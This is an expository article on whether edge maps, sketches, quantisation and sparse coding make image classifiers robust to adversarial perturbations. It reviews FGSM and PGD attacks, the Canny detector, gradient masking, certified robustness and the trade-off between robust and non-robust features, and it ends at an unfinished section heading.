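# Do edges, sketches and other reduced inputs protect image classifiers from adversarial attack?

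## Adversarial perturbations, edge maps and the claim being tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, come from training on labelled examples. Someone who knows which pixels to change, and how, can make these networks misclassify a picture by altering it so slightly that a person notices nothing. The small change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classification. As one reason for concern, they note that an attacker might use such a picture to make a self-driving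 car take unwanted actions.

One proposed remedy is to discard most of the image before the network receives it. A perturbation that nobody can see has to be in the fine detail, so keeping only outlines ought to remove it. Input abstraction here means any fixed or learned step that discards part of the image before classification. The best-known example is the edge map, an image that marks only the places where brightness changes sharply. With an abstraction $e$ and a classifier $f$, the protected system computes $f(e(x))$ for an image $x$ instead of $f(x)$.

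### Measuring a small change

To a computer, a greyscale picture is a list of brightness values, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A perturbation is a list of changes to those values, and researchers measure its size with one of three norms. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an attacker working under an L-infinity limit can change every pixel, but only by a small amount.

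The three norms can rank the same changes very differently. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 under all of them. Shifting every pixel of a 224-by-224 picture by 8/255 of the brightness range has an L0 size of 50,176, an L2 size of about 7 and an L-infinity size of about 0.03. Most people would miss the second change but might well spot the first. Carlini and Wagner treat all three norms as usable but note that none perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

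The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without both the norm and the budget. Budgets vary by dataset. *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses L-infinity budgets of 25/255 for Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Brightness in an ordinary digital image runs from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction.

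Clean accuracy is the share of pictures that a system classifies correctly when nobody attacks it. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Carlini and Wagner distinguish two ways of evaluating a network's robustness. One is to prove a lower bound, which is sound but hard. The other is to build attacks, which yield an upper bound. Nearly every robust accuracy in this field is an upper bound found by attack, so a better attack can only lower it, and a weak attack leaves it too high to be useful.

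### How attackers compute perturbations

Training a network requires a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which grows as the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on picture $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. An attacker can use the same function, because its gradient with respect to the picture, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel became brighter. Software computes this gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and multiplies the derivatives of successive operations.

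The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Every pixel moves by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why one crude step is enough with the example of a classifier that only multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, and the attacker shifts each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any pixel is still $\epsilon$. They hypothesize that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They also observe that an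 8-bit image already discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to finer changes. Input abstraction can be read as an extension of this observation, since coarsening the picture on purpose might remove many tiny shifts one by one before they can add up.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With $x^t$ for the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ for the step size and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations, the rule is:

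$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Each round takes a small step in a direction that increases the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back inside the budget. Under the L-infinity norm, the projection clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form, which starts from a random point inside the budget and also works for other norms. For L2, the step uses the gradient scaled to unit length instead of the gradient's sign. PGD-40 means PGD with 40 steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

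Adversarial training uses these attacks as a defence: the network trains on attacked pictures until it classifies them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's best perturbation $\delta$ for each picture, and the outer minimum picks the parameters that keep the average loss low under those perturbations. A low loss would amount to a guarantee, because the maximum covers every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate it. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. This assumes that the gradient helps the attacker find a perturbation, and several forms of input abstraction remove such a gradient.

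### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Assuming full knowledge tests the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings and can at most submit pictures and see the answers. NIST also recognises a range of gray-box attacks in between, where the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the parameters.

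Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, so an attacker without access to the target's gradient can still mount a transfer attack by training a substitute network, computing perturbations on it and trying them on the target. Carlini and Wagner argue that anyone proposing a defence should show that it stops such attacks.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the particular defence, and NIST's definition of white-box knowledge covers it. Published tests do not always meet that definition. For example, a researcher might compute a perturbation on an ordinary network, run the altered picture through an edge detector and feed the edges to a second network. The researcher may call the attack white-box because they had full access to the first network, but it is a transfer attack on the whole system, which includes the edge detector.

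### The Canny detector, stage by stage

Most work on edge-based defences uses the detector that John Canny published in 1986. OpenCV's *Canny Edge Detection*, a page in the manual of an image-processing library, describes the standard version. Its stages are:

1. Smoothing. A 5-by-5 Gaussian filter replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, which damps noise.
2. Brightness gradients. Two small filters, the Sobel filters, estimate how fast brightness changes horizontally ($G_x$) and vertically ($G_y$). The edge strength at a pixel is $G = \sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$, and its direction is $\tan^{-1}(G_y/G_x)$, which the detector rounds to one of four orientations.
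3. Thinning, or non-maximum suppression. A pixel keeps its strength only if that strength is a local maximum along the gradient direction, that is, across the edge. All other pixels drop to zero, and thick bands shrink to thin lines.
4. Double threshold. Pixels above an upper limit count as sure edges, and pixels below a lower limit count as background.
5. Linking, or hysteresis. A pixel between the two limits counts as an edge only if it connects to a sure edge. The output is a binary map in which every pixel is either edge or not.

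"Gradient" has two meanings here. The detector computes brightness gradients across the picture. The attacker wants the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which requires differentiating through all five stages.

Smoothing and the Sobel filters are differentiable because both are weighted sums, and the edge strength is differentiable except where the picture is perfectly flat. Thinning is only partly differentiable. The surviving strengths have derivatives, but the choice of which pixels survive changes in jumps, and so does the rounding of directions. The last two stages, thresholding and linking, have no useful derivative. A threshold gives the same output for almost any small change of its input and then flips all at once, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the flip. Goodfellow and colleagues note the same property of the sign function, which is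 a threshold at zero. Linking is a yes-or-no search over connected pixels, so its output also changes only in jumps.

Backpropagation multiplies derivatives, so a single zero factor makes the whole product zero. An attacker who naively applies FGSM to a classifier behind a Canny detector gets a gradient of zeros, adds $\epsilon$ times zero to the image and ends up with the original. The measured robust accuracy would then equal the clean accuracy, whatever the system's real weaknesses. Sun and colleagues therefore attack the detector using a smooth approximation of the stages that have no derivative, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They also propose Robust Canny, a variant of the detector with an extra noise-masking stage.

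### From fewer grey levels to a sketch

Input abstractions differ mainly in how much they discard, and edge maps are near one end of that range. The order below is rough, because most abstractions have a setting that changes how much they discard.

The mildest reduction is to use fewer brightness levels. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), the standard reference for this approach, cuts the number of bits per pixel or smooths the picture to give an attacker less room for manipulation. With 3 bits instead of 8, each colour channel has 8 levels instead of 256, but every object stays where it was and most of the texture is still visible. Lossy compression such as JPEG goes further by rewriting small blocks of the picture as mixtures of wave patterns and rounding off the components that people see least well. Sparse coding describes the picture, or each patch of it, as a combination of a few elements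 from a large stock.

Edge maps discard colour and shading. Learned edge detectors are neural networks trained to draw outlines, and their maps are continuous. HED, for example, gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, whereas the Canny detector's output is binary (Borji, 2020, *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*). Faint and strong edges therefore still differ in a learned map, and an attacker can differentiate through the network that drew it. A binary map keeps one bit per pixel, or about 50,000 of the original 1.2 million bits for a 224-by-224 colour picture.

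Human sketches are even sparser, and they are drawn by a person who decides which lines matter, not extracted from a photograph by a formula. One collection that Borji uses holds 20,000 drawings of objects in 250 categories. A classifier trained on sketches takes sparse drawings directly as input, so an attacker perturbs the drawing and has no preprocessing step to get through.

Some defences with "edge" or "shape" in their names do not reduce the input. One of Borji's two methods gives the network the edge map as an extra channel alongside the original image, so every pixel an attacker could exploit is still there. Such a method can show that edges are useful to a network, but it does not test whether discarding the rest of the image protects the network from attack.

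### Three views of what reduction achieves

The optimistic view is that reducing an image removes what the attacker needs. Borji starts from the observation that "edges are invariant to moderate imperceptible perturbations" and adds that people recognise objects largely by shape, while convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) lean towards texture, which may be the main reason that adversarial examples work. In *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise*, Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) put the hypothesis more cautiously for medical scans. They expect noise to disturb various regions of an image while edges stay relatively stable and carry the structure that a classifier needs. Neither paper promises immunity, but it would follow if edges were strictly invariant. If $e(x+\delta)$ equals $e(x)$ for every perturbation within the budget, then $f(e(x+\delta))$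 equals $f(e(x))$, and no such perturbation can change the classifier's answer.

Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker with a small budget per pixel will find it very hard to make a particular edge pixel appear or disappear, which is a reason to expect edge maps to be nearly invariant under attack. The weights of the usual 3-by-3 Sobel filter have absolute values that sum to 8, so a budget of eight brightness levels can change the horizontal response $G_x$ by at most 64, even if the image is smoothed first. A clean step from black to white produces a response of 1,020. The attacker therefore cannot erase the outline of a dark object on a white wall, but can add or remove the edge along a faint crease in a shirt, where the response is close to the detector's threshold. How well the argument holds depends on how many pixels in real pictures lie near a threshold and how much the classifier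 relies on them.

Sceptics argue that the apparent gain comes mostly from a failure of the attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) hold that many defences look strong only because they deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. This is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients when it follows from the way a defence is built. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual search no longer finds them. A Canny detector fits this description closely. Athalye and colleagues also stress that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extended the criticism to defences that had been evaluated with adaptive attacks, arguing that each defence needs an attack fitted to it and that a borrowed one often fails. They allow that some versions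 of the underlying techniques may improve robustness, provided a strong adaptive evaluation supports the claim.

A middle view is that reduction gives real but partial robustness and lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues ask whether edge features help "and if so, to what extent", and they accept the sceptics' rule that the attack must run through the edge detector. They conclude that edges do help, but reduce accuracy on clean images by an amount that depends on the data. Accuracy falls because colour and texture carry information about what an object is, and the classifier never receives them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023), a survey, sums up edge-based defences in much the same way. Some researchers now try to avoid this loss by changing how the network learns instead of changing its input. *The Shape of Events* (2026) trains an ordinary image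 classifier to imitate a teacher network that works from event-sensor data, which record changes in brightness. The aim is for the classifier to learn the teacher's reliance on shape.

These views differ on how far accuracy should fall when an attacker with the same budget optimises the attack through the edge detector instead of ignoring it. If edges are as stable as Borji's premise requires, accuracy should hardly fall. Athalye and colleagues would expect it to drop towards the level of an undefended network. A result in between favours the partial view, and then the loss of clean accuracy has to be weighed against the gain in robustness, ideally alongside the results of adversarial training on the same images.

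## What mathematics says about reducing the input

How far accuracy falls when an attacker works through the abstraction depends on what the attacker can make the abstraction produce. Write $B_\epsilon(x)$ for the set of all pictures within the budget of $x$, and $e(B_\epsilon(x))$ for the set of outputs that the abstraction $e$ gives for those pictures. The second set is the reachable set of $x$. For a picture with correct label $y$,

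$$f(e(x')) = y \ \text{ for all } x' \in B_\epsilon(x) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f(z) = y \ \text{ for all } z \in e(B_\epsilon(x)).$$

The system withstands every allowed attack on $x$ exactly when the classifier is right on everything in the reachable set. This is closer to a restatement than a theorem, but it separates the abstraction's role from the classifier's. The abstraction should keep the reachable set small, and the classifier has to be right on everything in it. The number of bits in the abstraction's output does not appear in the condition.

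A small reachable set is not enough, because an abstraction that turned every photograph into a blank page would have the smallest one possible. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines a robust feature as a function from pictures to numbers whose value barely changes under allowed perturbations but varies substantially across the dataset. In the paper's toy example, pictures form two clusters. Pictures in the same cluster are at most $4\epsilon$ apart, and pictures in different clusters are at least $10\epsilon$ apart. A feature that records only the cluster is perfectly robust, because the clusters remain separate even if every picture moves by $\epsilon$. A classifier that uses such features can be robust too, provided its output never changes much faster than its input. But the clusters may have nothing to do with the labels.

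Rounding gives the clearest positive result. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) studies a type of classifier borrowed from quantum computing, using inputs that are already binary or quantised. Rounding an attacked input back to the grid removes any L-infinity perturbation smaller than half a step, because each value is still closest to its original grid point. On inputs of zeros and ones, the rounded system's accuracy under FGSM equalled its clean accuracy at budgets up to 0.3, the largest reported. The paper attributes this to the input interface and does not claim that the classifier itself is robust.

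Most real measurements do not start on such a grid. *QCLR* (2026) describes a defence that rounds every input value to the nearest 0.1, for software that recognises human actions from the positions of a skeleton's joints. A value of 0.149 becomes 0.1 and a value of 0.151 becomes 0.2, so rounding turns a difference of 0.002 into one of 0.1, which is fifty times larger. Rounding protects values near the middle of an interval but exposes those near a boundary. *QCLR* also credits the rounding with "breaking the gradient propagation", which may hinder an attacker's search but does not remove anything from the reachable set.

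### A single bit that an attacker can flip

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 eight-bit values. One way to reduce these 24,576 bits to one is to subtract from each value its average over the dataset, multiply each difference by a random sign fixed in advance, add up the results and keep only the sign of the total.

An attacker who knows the signs can change every value so that all the changes move the total in the same direction. With a budget of 8/255, the total moves by up to $3{,}072 \times 8/255 \approx 96$. If the pixel values are independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total has a standard deviation of only $0.25\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 14$. The attacker can therefore flip the bit for any picture whose total is within about seven standard deviations of zero, which is practically all of them. Values already at black or white reduce the attacker's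 reach slightly, but not enough to matter. Real pixels are correlated, but with random signs the correlations cancel on average, so a standard deviation of 14 is still typical.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, prove a result of the same kind by comparing two labels, each of which is one bit. Their pictures consist of $d$ random values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the label depends on whether the first pixel exceeds one half, an attacker can flip it for a share $2\epsilon$ of pictures, which is about 6% at 8/255. If it depends on whether the sum of all pixels exceeds $d/2$, the share is at least

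$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2},$$

or about 92% for 3,072 values. A perfect classifier exists in both cases.

For linear abstractions, a standard measure of the difference is the $\infty \to 2$ operator norm, the greatest Euclidean change in the output that an L-infinity perturbation of size 1 can cause. Keeping all $N$ values of an image gives a norm of $\sqrt{N}$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. Keeping one pixel gives a norm of 1. Keeping one number that mixes all pixels equally, with weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{N}$, gives $\sqrt{N}$ again, so discarding 3,071 of the 3,072 dimensions does not reduce the norm. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the norm to obtain certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a budget can change the classifier's answer. It reports that low-rank representations (those with relatively few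 independent directions) that suit natural images have some robustness of their own and lead to better certificates.

### What the same budget does to an edge

An edge detector computes each output from a small neighbourhood, so changes cannot accumulate across the whole picture as they do in the one-bit example. For example, a long vertical boundary might separate a dark region from a light one, with a brightness difference, or contrast, of $c$. The horizontal Sobel filter weights the three pixels on one side by $-1, -2, -1$ and the three on the other side by $1, 2, 1$. Its output at the boundary is $4c$, and the attacker can change that by at most $8\epsilon$.

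Suppose the detector marks an edge wherever the output exceeds $4t$, which makes $t$ the threshold contrast. The attacker can erase a real edge only if $4c - 8\epsilon \le 4t$ and can create a false one only if $4c + 8\epsilon > 4t$. The attacker can therefore add or remove an edge only where the contrast $c$ is within $2\epsilon$ of $t$.

With $t = 0.2$ and a budget of 25/255, which Sun and colleagues use for Fashion MNIST, the margin is about 0.196. In a flat region the filter's output reaches at most 0.784, just below the 0.8 threshold, so the region stays blank. But real edges with a contrast of up to about 0.396, nearly 40% of the range from black to white, can disappear. At 8/255, only edges with a contrast between about 0.14 and 0.26 are at risk.

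The blank region is less safe than this suggests, because a full detector combines a horizontal and a vertical filter. The attacker can raise one output to $8\epsilon$ and the other to $4\epsilon$ at once, which gives an edge strength of $\sqrt{80}\,\epsilon$, or 0.877 in this example. False edges can therefore appear in flat regions. Raising the threshold contrast to 0.22 prevents them but lets the attacker erase real edges with a contrast of up to about 0.416. Any setting meant to mask noise, including the extra threshold in Robust Canny, involves the same trade-off.

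The smoothing stage reduces the effect of random noise relative to the edge, but not the effect of the worst attack. If the 5-by-5 filter has the common weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 (divided by 16) in each direction, smoothing lowers the output at the boundary from $4c$ to $2.5c$. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel causes an output with standard deviation $3.46\sigma$ without smoothing and $1.09\sigma$ with it, so the noise roughly halves relative to the edge. The largest change an attacker can cause falls from $8\epsilon$ to $5\epsilon$, in proportion to the edge, so the margin is still $2\epsilon$. The worst perturbation is itself a step, in which the attacker brightens the whole dark side by $\epsilon$ and darkens the whole light side by $\epsilon$. With or without smoothing, the output is then the same as for a boundary with a contrast of $c - 2\epsilon$. A test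 with random noise would therefore overstate how stable the edge map is under attack.

The later stages of the Canny detector can enlarge a small change. At an ideal boundary, the columns of pixels on either side have equal edge strength, and thinning keeps only one of them. A tiny perturbation can change which one it keeps, whatever the contrast, so it can shift an outline sideways by a pixel even when it is too weak to erase the outline.

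Linking can do more damage. Suppose the upper limit is 0.20, the lower limit is 0.10, and a crease 40 pixels long has 39 pixels with a contrast of 0.18 and one with a contrast of 0.21. The whole crease appears in the edge map because the 39 weaker pixels connect to the one above the upper limit. An attacker with a budget of 2/255 can lower that pixel's contrast by almost 0.016, which puts it below the upper limit and removes all 40 pixels from the edge map.

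### Counting what a quantiser can produce

For quantised pictures, the reachable set is easy to describe. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, study defences that replace each pixel with the nearest entry in a fixed list of brightness levels or colours. For each pixel, they find the entries that an attacker could make the system choose. Such an entry must be less than $2\epsilon$ farther from the pixel than the nearest entry is. The reachable set lies within the set of all combinations of these entries. If the classifier is right on every combination, the picture is certified against all attacks within the budget, including ones not yet invented.

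On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, two brightness levels are enough. Chen and colleagues certified 96.43% of test pictures at a budget of 0.1, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method they cite. At 0.3 they certified only 4.31%. The classifier failed the check on 0.02% of pictures, and the remaining 95.67% had more than $2^{25}$ combinations, which was too many to compute, so the true robustness at that budget is unknown.

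The problem is far worse for photographs. With a list of 300 colours, Chen and colleagues estimate that the median CIFAR-10 picture has about $300^{276}$ reachable outputs. To conclude that the system fails, they also need the premise that a network with ordinary training misclassifies some images very close to almost every picture, since a good enough classifier could be right on all the reachable outputs. If that premise holds, a set that large will almost certainly contain an image the network gets wrong.

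Quantisation replaces each pixel value with one from a list. Chen and colleagues use one-pixel images to explain why this can fail as a defence. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into $m$ intervals that belong alternately to two classes. If the list has far fewer than $m$ entries, each entry has to represent several intervals from both classes, and accuracy is poor. If it has about $m$ entries, they are so close together that a small perturbation moves the pixel from one to the next. Quantisation works when the data leave wide gaps between the values that matter. In an idealised model where pixels cluster tightly around well-separated values, Chen and colleagues prove that defending against a perturbation budget of $5\nu$ reduces to defending against errors of $\nu$ in the list. MNIST comes close to this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, but the colours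 of CIFAR-10 form no clear clusters.

The same method would apply to an edge map, where each pixel is certainly edge, certainly blank or undecided. Twenty-five undecided pixels allow up to about 33 million maps, although edge linking would rule out many of them.

### The sparsity ratio

The strongest published theorem in favour of reduction concerns sparse coding. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) analyses the same kind of weighted-sum classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues used as their example. Without a defence, the best L-infinity attack shifts the weighted sum in proportion to the number of pixels, $N$.

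Their front end first rewrites the picture as a combination of $N$ fixed patterns, for example wavelets, which are small localised ripples. It keeps the $K$ patterns with the largest coefficients, discards the rest and passes the rebuilt picture to the classifier. If the original picture really consists of $K$ patterns, the front end leaves it intact. The perturbation is spread over all $N$ patterns, and only the part that falls on the $K$ kept ones gets through. Marzi and colleagues prove that the front end shrinks the attack's effect by a factor of about $K/N$ when the attacker ignores it. Against an attacker who takes it into account, the factor is at most of order

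$$\frac{K \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(N)}{N},$$

where polylog stands for some power of the logarithm of $N$. With 2% of the patterns kept, the first result means an effect about fifty times smaller. The clean picture's own score does not shrink, so this is a real gain in safety margin.

The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The picture is exactly $K$-sparse. Real pictures are only approximately so, and a smaller $K$ distorts them more.
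- The attack does not change which patterns the front end keeps. A sufficient condition is that the smallest kept coefficient exceeds $2\epsilon$ times the largest sum of absolute values in any pattern. This is the Sobel margin again, with a coefficient in place of an edge.
- The weights are random and independent of each other, with a mean and median of zero.
- For the second result, each pattern is localised, meaning that the sum of its absolute values grows no faster than $\log N$.

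The last assumption excludes the fragile bit from earlier. If a single pattern covers the whole picture with values of $\pm 1/\sqrt{N}$, their absolute values add up to $\sqrt{N}$. For a CIFAR-10 picture, $N$ is 3,072, so the sum is about 55, whereas the logarithm of $N$ is about 8. Marzi and colleagues conclude that, in practice, wavelets should protect better than the spread-out waves of a cosine transform.

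The assumption about random weights is harder to accept, because training fits the weights to the data. If the weights lay entirely within the $K$ kept patterns, projecting onto those patterns would leave them unchanged, and the front end would not weaken an informed attack at all. Marzi and colleagues retrain their classifier on sparsified pictures, which moves the weights towards those patterns. The defence still worked well when they tested it on telling the digit 3 from the digit 7. Without the front end, an attack with a budget of 0.25, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, reduced accuracy from 98.20% to zero. With it, accuracy fell by about one percentage point when the attacker ignored the front end and by about four when the attacker allowed for it.

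*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) extends the theory to neural networks, building on Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that these are nearly linear. Many networks have units that are either on or off, and the network is exactly linear as long as none of them switches. The theory then applies to an equivalent set of weights for each picture. It leaves out the effect of units that do switch, which an attacker can exploit by taking large steps within the budget.

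The experiment by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggests that this omission matters. On all ten MNIST digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 and 3.5% of the patterns kept, the front end raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 5.12% to 61.04%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.31% to 98.97%. The 61.04% came from PGD with 100 random starts and repeated updates of which patterns the front end would keep. Testing with FGSM alone would have given 85.35%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget, reduced accuracy to 0.92%, but 94.18% of its images exceeded the L-infinity budget. The front end made adversarial perturbations larger in that norm but did not eliminate them.

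A later certificate shows the drawback of sparsity more directly. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) proves a guaranteed radius for classifiers that work on sparse codes. The radius depends on the encoder gap, which measures how far the unused patterns are from entering the code, and cannot exceed $\lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ is the parameter that controls sparsity. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the maximum radius from 0.1 to 0.15, but it also makes the code simpler and leaves the classifier with less information.

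### Robust and non-robust features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains why robustness can reduce accuracy even when the reduction seems to discard only noise, with a dataset simple enough to analyse completely. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, for example 95%. The other $d$ inputs are random numbers with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is tiny.

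Each weak input is almost useless alone, but with $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$ their average has the right sign more than 99% of the time. For $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta$ is 0.03. An attacker who can change each input by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06, can move the mean of every weak input from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the average then has the right sign less than 1% of the time. That change is far too small to flip the sign of $x_1$. Tsipras and colleagues call $x_1$ a robust feature and the weak inputs non-robust features.

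They prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against this attacker. For $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ scores 95% on both. More training data would not help, since the conflict is in the distribution itself.

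An abstraction that kept only $x_1$ would therefore be an excellent defence, though it would somewhat reduce clean accuracy. The example also confirms that the number of bits kept doesn't predict robustness, since the sign of $x_1$ and the sign of the average are one bit each, but only the first is robust.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard image datasets have the same structure, and that adversarial examples arise because networks rely on patterns that are highly predictive but brittle and meaningless to people. In one experiment, they altered pictures so that a network assigned them a chosen wrong class, then trained a new network on those pictures with that class as the label. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still learned useful patterns from the data. *Useful nonrobust features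 are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical pictures, which suggests that an edge-based classifier for scans, such as the one Kansana and colleagues propose, discards useful diagnostic information.

This account supports edge maps only if edges capture the robust features and little else. They may, since *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes robust features as strong signals and non-robust ones as weaker and more numerous, and a threshold on edge strength keeps strong signals and drops weak ones. But the edges must be strong relative to the perturbation the attacker is allowed, and many useful edges in photographs are faint. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that, for the models it analyses, the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust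 features. It leaves open how to identify useful non-robust features and how to replace them without losing accuracy.

Even a perfect filter for non-robust features would not necessarily stop all adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in the weights of one particular network. Filtering the data gives no protection against adversarial bugs, because a network trained on edge maps can have blind spots in its own weights.

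The information bottleneck is a well-known attempt to let a formula decide what to discard. It looks for a compressed version $Z$ of the input $X$ that maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the price of each bit kept. Applying it to the example from Tsipras and colleagues exposes a difficulty. The sign of $x_1$ and the sign of the average each cost exactly one bit. The first reveals about 0.71 bits about the label and the second about 0.98, so between these two the formula prefers the fragile one at every value of $\beta$. Nothing in it refers to an attacker.

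Experiments also suggest that an information bottleneck alone is not a strong defence. Earlier studies had reported that bottleneck models could be more robust than adversarially trained ones. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) tested them with a wider range of white-box attacks and concluded that obfuscated gradients had probably inflated those results. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) combines the bottleneck with training from two teacher networks, and names the difficulty of computing the bottleneck's two information terms as a major drawback.

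### When the attacker starts from the reduced picture

Besides their theorem, Ding and colleagues ran experiments that seem to favour reduction strongly. They altered whole datasets in ways that leave the pictures recognisable, then trained and attacked networks on the altered versions. Smoothing made MNIST digits less black-and-white. Saturation did the reverse for CIFAR-10, by pushing each pixel value $x$ towards 0 or 1:

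$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

At $p = 2$ the picture is unchanged, and as $p$ grows each colour channel approaches pure black and white. The study also ran a Canny edge detector over Fashion MNIST and treated the edge maps as a new dataset.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
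|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, heaviest smoothing | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation $p = 16$ | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Fashion MNIST, original | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, Canny edges | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The PGD budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the Fashion MNIST experiments followed the MNIST procedure. Smoothing or moderate saturation hardly changes clean accuracy but greatly changes robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues looked for a simple cause but did not find one. Pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which limits the attacker, but removing that restriction made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Greater distance between classes was correlated with greater robustness, but datasets with equal distances still differed in robustness.

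The attacker in these experiments perturbs the picture after the alteration, so none of these figures is the robust accuracy of a system that receives ordinary photographs. Ding and colleagues say explicitly that they treat each altered dataset as a new one and are not testing a preprocessing step. At $p = 16$, saturation changes a pixel value of 0.49 to about 0.19 and a value of 0.51 to about 0.81, so an attacker who changes the original photograph by five brightness levels can move the saturated pixel by 0.61, nearly twenty times the budget in the experiment.

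Two binary edge maps that differ at all differ by 1 in at least one pixel, so an attacker who can change each pixel of the map by at most 0.3 can never turn it into another valid edge map. An attacker who alters the photograph has no such limit on the map, and can produce any version in which a faint edge has appeared, shifted or vanished.

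## How an attack is adapted to a preprocessing step that has no gradient

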